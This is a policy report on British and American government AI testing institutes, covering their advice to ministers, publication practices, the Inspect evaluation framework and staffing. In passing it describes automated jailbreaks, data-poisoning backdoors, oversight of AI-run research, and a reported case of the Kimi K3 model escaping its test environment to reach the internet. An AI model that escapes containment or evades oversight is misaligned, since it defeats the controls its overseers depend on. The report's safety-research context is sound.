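According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the letter drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. The magazine reported that Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the company's research work involved AI substantially, but Anthropic hadn't recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.

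OpenAI's figures were consistent with this. The average researcher there was directing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. At OpenAI's public prices, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. If agents write ten times as much code but researchers throw most of it away, the next model may not arrive much sooner. The directors noted that shortages of computing power and training data, among other things, could slow progress. Models also struggle to interpret ambiguous results by themselves. Still, the directors thought AI-assisted research could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027.

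Their argument holds even without full automation. Suppose agents at a company run 1,000 experiments a week and its researchers can check only 100. The company has to let other AI systems check the remaining 900. If those systems miss a flaw, it can affect how the company trains its next model, which may then help check the model after that.

Governments might also learn too late that a model is doing research. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. A government institute that tests only models about to be released would miss this period of internal use.

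The directors wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". They also saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times. They planned to publish draft voluntary standards for developers within weeks, covering the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management.

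The main weakness of the evidence is that many of the letter's figures were, as the directors acknowledged, the companies' own internal estimates. The government created the institute so that it wouldn't have to rely on companies' claims. The institute can attack a chatbot's safeguards itself, but it can't easily measure how OpenAI's staff spend their day. Ministers who want better evidence on this subject may need to give the institute more access to companies' internal work.

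### What Burnham added

Burnham presented the institute's judgement alongside his own political conclusions, and news reports sometimes ran the two together.

| Subject | The institute's letter | Burnham and his office |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and this is accelerating | The world is approaching a dangerous "tipping point" |
| Control | Capabilities could outpace oversight, with high uncertainty | Humans must always retain control over AI |
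| Developers | Draft voluntary standards | Openness about risks, fast reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts |
| Government | Advice to the prime minister | A new Cabinet committee and an international agreement |

News reports differ on the source of the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed it to the letter, and WSOC-TV attributed it to Burnham. Both could be right, since he was reading passages aloud.

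The information about cyber attacks came from a different source. Burnham told the committee that AI tools had enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. He based this on the speed and nature of the attack, and investigators hadn't yet established who was responsible. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he didn't break down his figures for the rise in AI-assisted attacks in November, so they don't distinguish a few large attacks from many minor ones.

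ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* linked Burnham's warning to the institute's research on how quickly AI's cyber abilities were growing. That research is relevant to the attacks, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can design a better AI. A model could become very good at breaking into networks and still be bad at choosing which experiment to run next.

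Burnham's tone was also stronger than the letter's. The directors had written "highly uncertain", but he spoke of a tipping point, although he also told the committee that AI could be "a major force for good". Politicians often have to act on a possibility, and a prime minister who waited for certainty could be too late. But someone who heard only his warning would probably think the institute was more confident than it was.

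### What happened next

Burnham had Downing Street publish the directors' letter on 30 November. That evening it also published a two-page letter from him to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

He announced a Cabinet committee on AI and said he would chair it. The committee could settle disputes between ministers who want to attract AI companies and those who want to restrict them. It also gives ministers a regular forum for considering the institute's advice after it reaches Narayan.

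Burnham's international plan was a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which G20 members would agree to in November 2027, when Britain hosts their summit. 10 Downing Street said the institute would publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

The timetable fits poorly with the letter, because if research could accelerate sharply in 2027, an agreement at the end of that year might come too late to control the change. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the summit. A deal would also need US support, and President Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

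At home, Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defences and promised a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. The government would also amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to require a review of whether the Bill's rules should cover government services. These measures were mainly a response to the attack. The Budget had already put another £500 million into AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services, so the letter didn't cause that spending either.

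He didn't announce a law requiring developers to let the institute test their models. Ritchie points out that Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for developers of the most powerful models. Narayan had written in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Stuart Harvey, the chief executive of a data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

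It is hard to say how much the letter itself changed Burnham's mind. *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, a profile Manthorpe wrote shortly before Burnham took office, reported that Burnham and his team didn't see AI as a priority in itself. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet. He credited Narayan with greatly improving everyone's understanding of the issues over the following months, which suggests his view had been changing since the summer.

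Burnham had also held a call with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. On 30 November, Amodei called for the US government to have the power to halt development temporarily, and OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable AI becomes, The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. Burnham was therefore hearing similar warnings from the institute and the companies it tests. That makes the warnings harder to dismiss, but they weren't fully independent, because the institute had used the companies' data.

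Commentators disagreed about how impressive the response was. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as calling that week a significant shift for a prime minister who had put domestic issues first. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought Burnham had become "truly exercised" only after the attack and the letter, and should have done so sooner. Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case an attack disabled the first, which is sensible protection against a bank failure but has little to do with AI systems that build their successors.

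### Should governments publish this kind of advice?

Publishing the letter let outsiders check the reasoning. Readers could see that the directors relied partly on companies' estimates, and could compare the letter's phrase "highly uncertain" with the prime minister's speech. If he had only described confidential advice, they would have had to trust his description. Publication also protects the institute, because ministers can't easily blame it later for claiming more confidence than it did.

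This could draw the institute into a political argument. When Peter Kyle renamed it, he said its staff "are not politicians – nor should they be". DSIT said the institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, a public summary of two years of tests, wasn't meant to make policy recommendations. The November letter was different because Burnham used it the next day to support a major international campaign, so opponents of that campaign now have a reason to attack the institute's judgement. Even before the letter, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew.

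Britain had a similar problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2020 the government published minutes from September in which its scientific advisers had listed a short national lockdown among the measures to consider immediately. Ministers hadn't imposed one. The leader of the opposition called for one the next day, and the scientists' private advice became an argument against the government.

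Officials who expect publication may also write more carefully. A director might leave out an estimate that a company's safeguards will fail within a year, because the company would read it and might refuse to share its next model. The directors could give that estimate in a confidential paper, and they may well have done so in November. A letter written for publication may therefore be a poor guide to what ministers hear in private.

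Ministers may also publish only the advice that suits them. Burnham published advice that supported what he wanted to do, but a prime minister who received a letter calling a favourite policy dangerous might not publish it. The government could avoid much of this problem by having the institute publish its assessment of the evidence on fixed dates, whatever the conclusion, while its officials gave ministers options and recommendations in confidence. Outsiders could then check the science without learning what officials thought of each policy.

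### The American route

Test results from the US centre normally go through NIST and the Commerce Secretary to the White House, separately from the classified cyber tests that Trump ordered in June 2026. American officials also write papers with options and recommendations. Federal law lets agencies withhold much of the advice they receive before a decision.

A US Commerce Secretary can do more with the advice than a British minister can. Howard Lutnick's export controls cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable, which Manthorpe wrote caused a major panic among AI thinkers outside the United States. Britain has no comparable power over a model that an American company develops and runs in the United States.

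That dispute is the closest to a documented case of an American test changing a decision. Lutnick lifted the controls after the centre's researchers examined Anthropic's safeguards. But the public evidence that their verdict was favourable comes from Anthropic, and Lutnick could have had other reasons, such as complaints from foreign customers. No public evidence connects his original decision to a test by the centre.

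The classified process makes the links between technical findings and advice even harder to trace. Its framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell which results would lead officials to warn a company, delay a release or do nothing.

The evidence of influence is better in Britain. Two days after the institute published its findings on Mythos Preview, two ministers wrote to businesses and cited the institute's testing. But Anthropic had already warned publicly that the model was too dangerous to release, and that warning alone might have persuaded them to write.

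## What the institutes publish and what they keep back

Most of what government testers find stays private. The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but had published only a few reports on particular models. UK AISI publishes far more, though it has said since 2024 that it will release only part of its results.

### Why people disagree about publishing

Researchers want to publish because their field judges them by their papers, and someone who spends years writing reports that only people in government can read will struggle to build a reputation. Publication also improves the work. If a chemistry test contains wrong answers, a university chemist may spot errors that the small team behind the test has stopped noticing.

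Developers share unreleased models in confidence, and their competitors could learn from a report what a model can do or when it is coming out. A company that dislikes a report can also refuse to share its next model.

Security officials worry more about attackers. Reporting that a model's safeguards against biological misuse failed is a useful warning, but including the prompts that defeated them would give attackers instructions. Ministers want to hear about a dangerous result before the public does, so that they can prepare advice and answers for journalists. They probably had early notice of the Mythos Preview findings, since their April 2026 letter to businesses followed so quickly.

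Software companies have long handled this problem with a compromise called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the company privately and publishes the details only after the company has fixed it. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute published work with the NCSC on how far this approach could apply to AI safeguards. They thought new programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic that pay outsiders for reporting flaws could help. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they also warned that sorting through the reports could take a lot of work.

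The compromise is less reliable for AI models. An engineer can often repair a software bug by changing a few lines of code, but a trick that gets past one model's safeguards may work on others too, and retraining may only make the trick harder to use. A tester who waits for a complete fix may therefore never publish.

### What UK AISI releases

UK AISI set out its policy in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* in early 2024. Under this policy, it keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, and restricts proprietary, sensitive and national security information. The concern about manipulation is reasonable, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them.

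The institute has become more open than this policy suggests, at least about individual models. Its first results, in May 2024, covered five models that it called red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) described the results as partial and noted that the institute hadn't named the models or said whether it had the latest versions. According to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, the models were publicly available, so it was a little odd that readers couldn't tell which results belonged to which model.

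The institute may have wanted to avoid looking like a certification body. In its summary of the policy, the trade association techUK (2024) stressed that the institute didn't intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe".

By November 2025, the institute was naming models. That month it published results on whether three Claude models behaved as intended, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Its 2026 reports on Mythos Preview gave more detail, including the number of attempts, the token limit and the test's limitations.

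Research papers are usually about a method or a type of risk. The institute presented several at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. That October it published work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training text. The researchers found that about 250 planted documents could create a hidden flaw, even in larger models trained on much more text. A result like this could help an attacker a little, but every developer needs to know it, and telling them all privately would be difficult.

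The institute also publishes on more sensitive subjects. Its red team has described an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different questions. The team said the technique works against the best defended systems.

#### The Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025 for a wider audience than that of its research papers. The government wanted the report to improve public understanding and build trust, according to its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Officials also planned to use the report to inform policy and guide their work with developers.

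In a DSIT statement, Jade Leung, then the institute's Chief Technology Officer, called it "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far" on the pace of AI. That may well be true, but few other governments had published anything comparable.

Developers have less reason to object to a report on trends than to a report on one model, and officials don't have to rush it out before a release date. But trend reports go out of date quickly. By February the institute had already revised its estimate of how fast cyber abilities were growing, and a company planning its defences would have needed the newer figure.

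#### Results for developers and officials

The institutes share some findings only with the developer, so that its engineers can fix a flaw, and others only with parts of government. The AI Security Institute says in its research agenda that it can't publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive.

The companies sometimes make private findings public. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of how they had worked with the British and American testers to find and fix weaknesses. UK AISI welcomed the posts and directed its readers to them. The public learns more this way, but a company writing about its own flaws is likely to choose the ones it has fixed.

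### Who can change or stop a report

UK AISI calls itself "an independent evaluator". It is independent of AI companies, but ministers have to approve its reports on individual models, so a minister who dislikes a finding may be able to delay its publication.

The full terms of the institute's agreements with developers aren't public, so outsiders don't know whether developers see drafts or can object to them. Developers probably see at least part of some drafts, because the institute has promised to protect proprietary information and often only the company can tell which details are secret.

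Developers have demanded the power to approve other testers' reports before publication. In August 2025, the nonprofit METR disclosed in its report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. METR had received sensitive information from the company under a confidentiality agreement. The disclosure let readers take the approval condition into account, though it doesn't show that OpenAI changed any conclusions.

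A developer should be able to correct a factual mistake or ask government testers to remove a trade secret, such as how it trained the model, but not to remove the finding that its safeguards failed. The testers could add a sentence to each report saying who reviewed the draft and what the reviewers could change, without revealing any secrets.

### Inspect, the institute's free testing software

UK AISI has made Inspect, one of its main tools, available for free since spring 2024. Inspect is a software framework for building and running evaluations, each of which has a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

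Suppose a team wants to know whether a model can find a password hidden in a folder of files. The dataset is the list of tasks, each with the model's instructions and the correct answer. It has four folders with a different password in each, and the first password is "heron-42".

The solver runs the model on each task. A simple solver sends the model a question and records its reply. For this test, the team would choose one that lets the model open and search files and work through several steps, but stops it after 50 messages. The files would be in a sandbox so the model couldn't damage the team's computers.

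The scorer then grades the answer. If it only checked whether "heron-42" appeared anywhere in the model's reply, it would also accept "I don't know, but it isn't heron-42", so the team could require an exact match instead. For questions with many acceptable answers, such as how to repair a failed experiment, the team could have a second AI model grade the replies, though that model can make mistakes too.

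If the team runs each of the four tasks five times and the model finds the password in 13 of the 20 attempts, its success rate is 65%. Inspect also saves a log of the model's messages and tool use, which a researcher can read to see whether the model searched for the password or guessed it.

The parts are separate, so the team can change one at a time. To run the same test on a new model, the team only has to change the model name. If they keep the model and change the solver, they can see how much the solver's tools helped. This helps the team answer an official who asks whether a higher score came from a better model or a more generous test.

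Several well-known testers outside government use Inspect. METR moved its time horizon tests to Inspect in January 2026, and Epoch AI uses it for many of its benchmarks. The AI Security Institute said in its June 2026 advertisement for a Chief Research Officer that researchers worldwide use Inspect, but gave no number. A reliable total may not exist, because people can download Inspect without registering. Automated systems also often download the same software many times, which would inflate a count of downloads.

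The AI Security Institute says it releases tools such as Inspect so that other researchers can use and build on them. The institute also benefits, because outside users find bugs and write new tests that its staff can run with little extra work, and new recruits may already know the software. Shared tools also make it easier to compare results from different organisations.

The government gives up very little by releasing Inspect. Someone who downloads it gets the software for running a test, but not the institute's private questions or any intelligence behind them. The main demand is probably on the engineers' time, since they have to maintain the software and help outside users.

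### The American record

In late 2024, the British and American institutes published two joint reports on American models they had tested before release. The November report covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was tested on biology, cyber attacks, software development and safeguards. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The December report covered OpenAI's o1. Both companies continued to work with the testers, so at least some developers can tolerate public criticism.

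The best-known reports since then have been about Chinese models:

| Model | Developer's country | Publisher | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | United States | Both institutes | November 2024 |
| o1 | United States | Both institutes | December 2024 |
| Several DeepSeek models | China | US centre | September 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | US centre | Tested in November 2025 |
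| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | US centre | May 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | US centre | July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | China | Both institutes | July 2026 |

The centre often reports how far a Chinese model is behind American ones. The centre, then called CAISI, found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro later took its place but was still about eight months behind the best American models.

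The GLM-5.2 assessment is a good example of what these reports contain. CAISI (2026) judged that the model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. Its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. The full 21-page assessment draws on the centre's own tests and results Z.ai reported (CAISI, 2026).

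Publishing on Chinese models is easier because most are open-weight. The centre can download them without signing a confidentiality agreement and doesn't need the developer's goodwill to test the next one. It is also easier politically, because in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the Trump administration told the centre to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". In a letter released by his office, Republican senator Ted Budd, who defended the centre in June 2026, praised its DeepSeek reports for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

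As a result, Americans can learn more from their own government's testers about Chinese models than about the American ones they are more likely to use. The reports include American models for comparison but don't always name them. The text of the Kimi K3 report compares that model with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without identifying them.

### The halt reported in June 2026

The original source for the halt on model assessments is a Wall Street Journal article of 9 June 2026, carried in the Hindustan Times. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the halt would last while the government put Trump's June order into effect. The centre continued to test models and share results inside government.

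The White House neither confirmed nor denied this. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda and that the administration was "working closely together". No written instruction has become public.

The newspaper's sources also said that White House officials had told the centre to take down its May announcement of three new testing agreements. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the Commerce Department removed it without explanation. The removal made little practical difference because press release sites had already copied the text. The announcement contained no test results, so its removal is hard to explain as a way of keeping dangerous information from attackers.

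The halt was either incomplete or short. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out on 17 July, a little over five weeks after the article. On 23 July the centre and UK AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and updated it on 12 August.

The Kimi K3 report was a useful public warning. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July, four days after the report appeared. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the model completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests of exploiting known software flaws, it never took full control of the target program, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average. A company with weak defences could learn from the report that a model capable of attacking it would soon be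 free to download, and that stronger models already existed.

Like Budd, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, objected to the restrictions. In August he asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why officials had blocked the centre's reports. He also complained that the centre had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The main findings of the GLM-5.2 assessment are consistent with this, because they cover capabilities, safeguards and security but not censorship. Khanna asked for an answer by 1 September, and no reply has been made public.

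The centre still publishes guidance, so the Associated Press's November report that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. In October, the centre and two security agencies released ten recommended practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions. They advised companies to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in a system's setup, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. On 24 November, the centre asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, which is how much more people can do with an AI model than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives 22 February as the deadline for comments.

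These documents explain how to test models and respond to incidents, but don't include results for any particular model. By the end of November, there was no publicly known assessment of a new model after Kimi K3. The administration may have allowed reports on Chinese models for a few weeks and then tightened the rules again. Or the centre, with a small staff and no permanent director, may not have finished another assessment. The original reason for the halt should have weakened in August, when the White House completed the order's testing framework.

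### Whether the secrecy is worth it

Secrecy is easiest to defend for test questions, because developers may accidentally train models on them once they are online. Scale AI and the US centre therefore withheld the data for their chemistry benchmark, DualChem, while Scale released results. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. FedScoop reported that the models also answered most questions they had recognised as possibly dangerous, which showed a weakness in their safeguards.

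The institutes also have good reason to withhold working jailbreaks, intelligence about real attackers and flaws that a company is still fixing. They have much less reason to withhold a model's overall score or the number of attempts. An attacker gains little from learning that a model succeeded six times out of ten, but a reader who doesn't know the number of attempts can't judge whether the result is reliable.

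Outside checking matters most for models that haven't been released. With an open-weight model, other researchers can repeat the government's work and sometimes find something new. Khanna's letter cites security researchers who reported in August that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. The two institutes hadn't included this in the findings they published in July. Only the developer and its chosen testers can check an unreleased model, and the US centre is most secretive about these models.

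Keeping results private can also damage public trust. If a minister announces that the institute is testing a new model and the public hears nothing more, people can't tell whether the model passed, failed or is still being tested. Some will assume the worst, while others will be reassured simply because the model was tested. In UK AISI's founding policy, the UK government argued that states should provide "publicly accountable evaluations", which they can't do if the public never hears about the results.

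For every test of a model that has since been released, I think both institutes should publish the model version, the date, the number of attempts, the main result and whether the developer reviewed the text. They could delay the report for a few weeks if a company needed time to fix something. Some developers might respond by sharing less, which would be a real loss, but Anthropic and OpenAI accepted more detailed reports than this in 2024.

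Recruitment is another reason to publish. UK AISI offers researchers the chance to publish as part of the job, and candidates can read its papers to judge the quality of its work. The US centre has a lower pay cap and fewer recent results, so a strong researcher has less reason to choose it over a company or university. There is no public evidence yet that the centre has lost recruits because of the halt. Such evidence would be hard to find, because people who decide against applying rarely say so publicly.

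## Why staff leave, where they go, and conflicts of interest

Neither UK AISI nor the US centre has published how many of its researchers leave each year. UK AISI's leaders treated retention as a priority in 2026, so they presumably count departures. The only public evidence is contract lengths, a few career histories and the record of early 2025, when the US institute was in danger of losing most of its staff at once.

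### What is known about turnover

No staff turnover rate for UK AISI alone seems to be public. The nearest official figure covers DSIT, the department that housed the institute until July 2026. When a parliamentarian asked how many staff had left DSIT since its creation, the government answered 148, counting from the department's first records, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that collects parliamentary questions. The figure doesn't separate the institute's researchers from other staff, so it doesn't give a turnover rate for either group.

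Some of the AI Security Institute's best-known researchers have left, including Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, whom it describes as "former" on its careers page. That doesn't show that researchers in general leave quickly, because leaders' departures make the news, while an engineer can leave without anyone outside noticing. The institute is also only three years old, so everyone who has left did so after a short stay, and that would be true even if most of the current staff were going to stay for ten years.

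Contract lengths at least show how long the institute plans to keep people. The 15 highly paid recruits it appointed by exception between April and October 2025 all got 24-month contracts, which end between roughly April and October 2027. If the institute neither extended these contracts nor made the recruits permanent, it would lose more than a tenth of its technical staff in about six months.

The institute expected its Chief Research Officer to stay for one year and its Director for three. The civil service calls this an "assignment duration", the time a senior official should spend in one post to achieve the agreed results. It isn't binding, but applicants had to confirm that they accepted it.

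The chair's terms have been short too. Ian Hogarth was appointed for 18 months, then two months, then ten, according to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. The last term ended in December 2025, but he was still chair in June 2026, so the government has presumably renewed his appointment.

In November 2026 the institute's careers page listed no openings for technical researchers. The institute may have had few vacancies, or it may have slowed hiring after the government abolished its parent department.

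### What turnover would do to a technical team

The effect of turnover depends on how long people stay and how long it takes to replace them. In a hypothetical example, if UK AISI kept 100 technical staff at work and they stayed two years on average, about 50 would leave each year. If each post took six months to refill, about 25 posts would be empty at any time.

| Assumed average stay | Departures per year | Empty posts, six months to refill | Empty posts, three months to refill |
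|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 50 | 25 | About 13 |
| Three years | 33 | 17 | About 8 |

The institute would need 125 posts to keep 100 people at work if staff stayed for two years, and 117 if they stayed for three. If it had only 100 posts, about 20 would be empty in the first case and 14 in the second.

Refilling a post could plausibly take six months, given the institute's selection process, background checks and recruits' notice periods. It could take longer if the recruit needs developed vetting.

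New staff also need time to learn the work. If that takes three months, about 13 of the 100 people at work are still learning when the average stay is two years, compared with about eight when it is three years. Keeping researchers for an extra year would therefore give the institute more trained testers without raising its target for staff at work. Halving the time it takes to refill a post would reduce vacancies slightly more, but it wouldn't reduce the number of people who need training.

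These are averages, and some departures disrupt the work much more than others. A cyber team of ten can probably manage without one of its engineers for six months, but it may have to postpone a test if that engineer is the only one who knows how the simulated network works.

### Why people leave and where they go

Few people have explained publicly why they left, and the announcement about Jade Leung mentioned only personal circumstances. Some departures are planned from the start. Rob Reich, whom Stanford lent to the US institute, said he worked there full time from April to January.

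Better pay at companies is an obvious reason to leave, though no public survey shows how many researchers leave for that reason. Reorganisations may be another reason. After Andy Burnham's government disbanded DSIT, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that a new department would take 12 months to organise, which he called "an eternity in AI". Computer Weekly reported that he asked for reassurance that the institute would keep its momentum. It isn't known whether anyone left because of the change.

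Some documented moves keep a person's knowledge inside government. Adam Beaumont returned to GCHQ, where he can explain to colleagues what the institute's tests measure, and Oliver Ilott moved to a more senior post in the parent department. The institute still has to replace them, but the government as a whole may gain from having people elsewhere who understand the institute's work.

Others went to research organisations. Antony Declercq, the institute's former Head of Institutional Strategy, now works on frontier AI policy at RAND Europe. According to RAND, he had led the UK government's work on how to design institutions for regulating AI security, and he now studies how governments can move from voluntary cooperation to enforceable safeguards. A RAND researcher can argue publicly for such safeguards before ministers have decided on them, which a serving official can't easily do. The institute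 lost his experience while ministers were still considering whether to regulate developers.

Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk at the institute, moved to the Constellation Institute, an American nonprofit. GovInsider reported that he develops programmes there and mentors AI safety researchers in Britain and the United States. His former institute could later recruit some of them. Another strategy official left to become the first chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

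These three worked mainly on policy and strategy. Where ordinary researchers and engineers go is much harder to trace, so nobody outside the institutes can say what share of them join frontier developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined one such developer, Anthropic, in 2025, after her institute had tested one of Anthropic's models.

A developer that hires a former tester gains someone who knows what governments worry about, which can lead to better safeguards, but who also knows how the government tests the developer's models. Former UK officials still have to keep the institute's secrets, but those secrets could influence their work. If a former tester knew that the institute's cyber tests rarely include Apple computers, for example, that could affect which dangers they decide their new employer should work on first. The institute can reduce this problem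 by replacing its private tests regularly.

### The US dismissals of early 2025

American institute staff faced a more sudden threat to their jobs. On the first day of Donald Trump's second term, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sent federal agencies a memo suggesting that they consider dismissing probationary employees. These are mostly people in their first year or two in a job, but they can include experienced officials who have recently changed agencies or been promoted. Probationary status does not imply poor performance.

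Probationary employees have few rights against dismissal. The US institute was so new that virtually all of its staff were on probation, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025). Its author, Dean Ball, later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and has since joined OpenAI, as he announced on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

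On 19 February 2025, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and that this would leave the institute "gutted". NIST had roughly 3,400 employees, according to Meyer's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025), so the plan covered about 15% of them. But Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that up to about 500 people could go, that some had received verbal notice, and that officials hadn't made a final decision.

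The actual dismissals came on Monday 3 March and were far fewer. Axios' *DOGE cuts NIST staff* (2025) and Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) both put the number at 73. More than half of the 73 had worked on the CHIPS programme, which pays companies to make semiconductors in the United States.

| Group | Reported plan, February 2025 | Reported dismissals, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
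| NIST as a whole | 497 | 73 |
| CHIPS programme | 57% of incentives staff and 67% of research staff | 42 |
| US AI Safety Institute | No number, but "gutted" | No number, and no technical staff among the 73 |

No report gives the number of institute staff dismissed. Axios wrote that NIST dismissed no technical staff, but some of the 31 people dismissed from outside the CHIPS programme may have done policy or administrative work at the institute. Ball wrote three days after the dismissals that the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition". The institute probably lost few people to the dismissals, and perhaps none. Articles from February that describe it as gutted were reporting planned cuts.

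It isn't clear why NIST dismissed far fewer people than planned. A federal court in California had ruled that OPM lacked the authority to order other agencies to dismiss staff, and OPM revised its memo to make clear that it wasn't ordering them to. NIST may also have decided that it couldn't spare its technical staff.

The threat could have harmed the institute even without dismissals. Its researchers spent at least two weeks not knowing whether they would keep their jobs, and most of them had skills that companies wanted. Some may have started looking elsewhere, though no one has published a count of resignations. The institute might also have been unable to replace most of those who left. According to AAU, an association of American research universities, Trump had ordered a plan under which agencies would hire at most one person for every four who left.

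The timing was particularly bad for AI recruitment because the people the government had just persuaded to join were the easiest to dismiss. The Biden administration's effort to recruit AI specialists had brought in 250 by October 2024, Lawfare reported. A former senior Commerce official who had worked closely with the institute told Axios (*How AI safety is dying in government*, 2025) that the Trump administration's dislike of AI safety might do little harm at first, but that no longer knowing what the most powerful models could do would become dangerous later.

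### Testing a past or future employer

Many people who can test frontier models well have worked for a company that builds them. A researcher like Irving, who came from OpenAI and DeepMind, knows where a company's safeguards are likely to be weak, which is a good reason to hire him.

The conflict of interest is clearest when testers still own shares in a former employer. Suppose a tester holds £200,000 of shares in a company whose new model has failed a safety test. A damaging report could lower the share price, so the tester has a reason to understate the failure. If the tester owned shares in a competitor, a harsh report might make them money.

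Selling the shares doesn't remove every conflict. The tester may have friends at the company, or may have helped build the safeguards that the institute is now trying to break. Someone who left the company after an argument could be too severe. A tester who hopes to work for the company in a year also has a reason to avoid annoying it. A manager would find this conflict harder to detect, because the tester may not have told anyone or applied yet.

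The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, which means stepping aside from the affected work or decisions. This can leave a small team short of people and expertise. If three of a team's eight testers recently came from OpenAI, recusing them from tests of an OpenAI model removes the people who know the company's methods best. A manager could instead let them help design the attacks but have someone else score the results and write the conclusions.

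### Rules in Britain and the United States

Both countries have general rules for civil servants, but neither institute has published detailed rules of its own for researchers who come from frontier developers.

| Subject | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Officials declare holdings that their work could affect, and must follow instructions to sell | Working on a matter that affects one's own finances can be a crime, with an exemption for small holdings of publicly traded shares |
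| Recent employers | Departments mostly decide case by case who should step aside | Officials normally step aside for a year from matters involving a recent employer, unless the agency authorises them to take part |
| Later jobs | Some jobs need approval for up to two years after leaving | Former officials can never represent a company to the government on a specific matter they worked on |

The American share rule is stricter because it is part of criminal law. It also covers shares that belong to a spouse or a child under 18, and companies the official is negotiating a job with. An exemption normally lets officials work on a matter that involves particular companies if they hold no more than $15,000 of publicly traded shares in them. The exemption doesn't cover shares in a private company, so a researcher with even a small stake in a private AI developer would usually have to sell it, get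 a waiver or step aside.

The American rules on jobs after government have a large gap. A former tester who worked on an agreement with Anthropic couldn't contact the government on Anthropic's behalf about that agreement, but could usually join the company immediately and advise it privately. The most senior officials also have to wait before they contact their old department.

Britain's Business Appointment Rules can delay a departing official's move to a new job. Approval may come with a waiting period or a ban on lobbying the government. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) handled applications from former ministers and the most senior officials until October 2025, when the government abolished it and gave its work to other bodies. Most of the institute's staff are too junior to have come under ACOBA and would have applied to their department instead.

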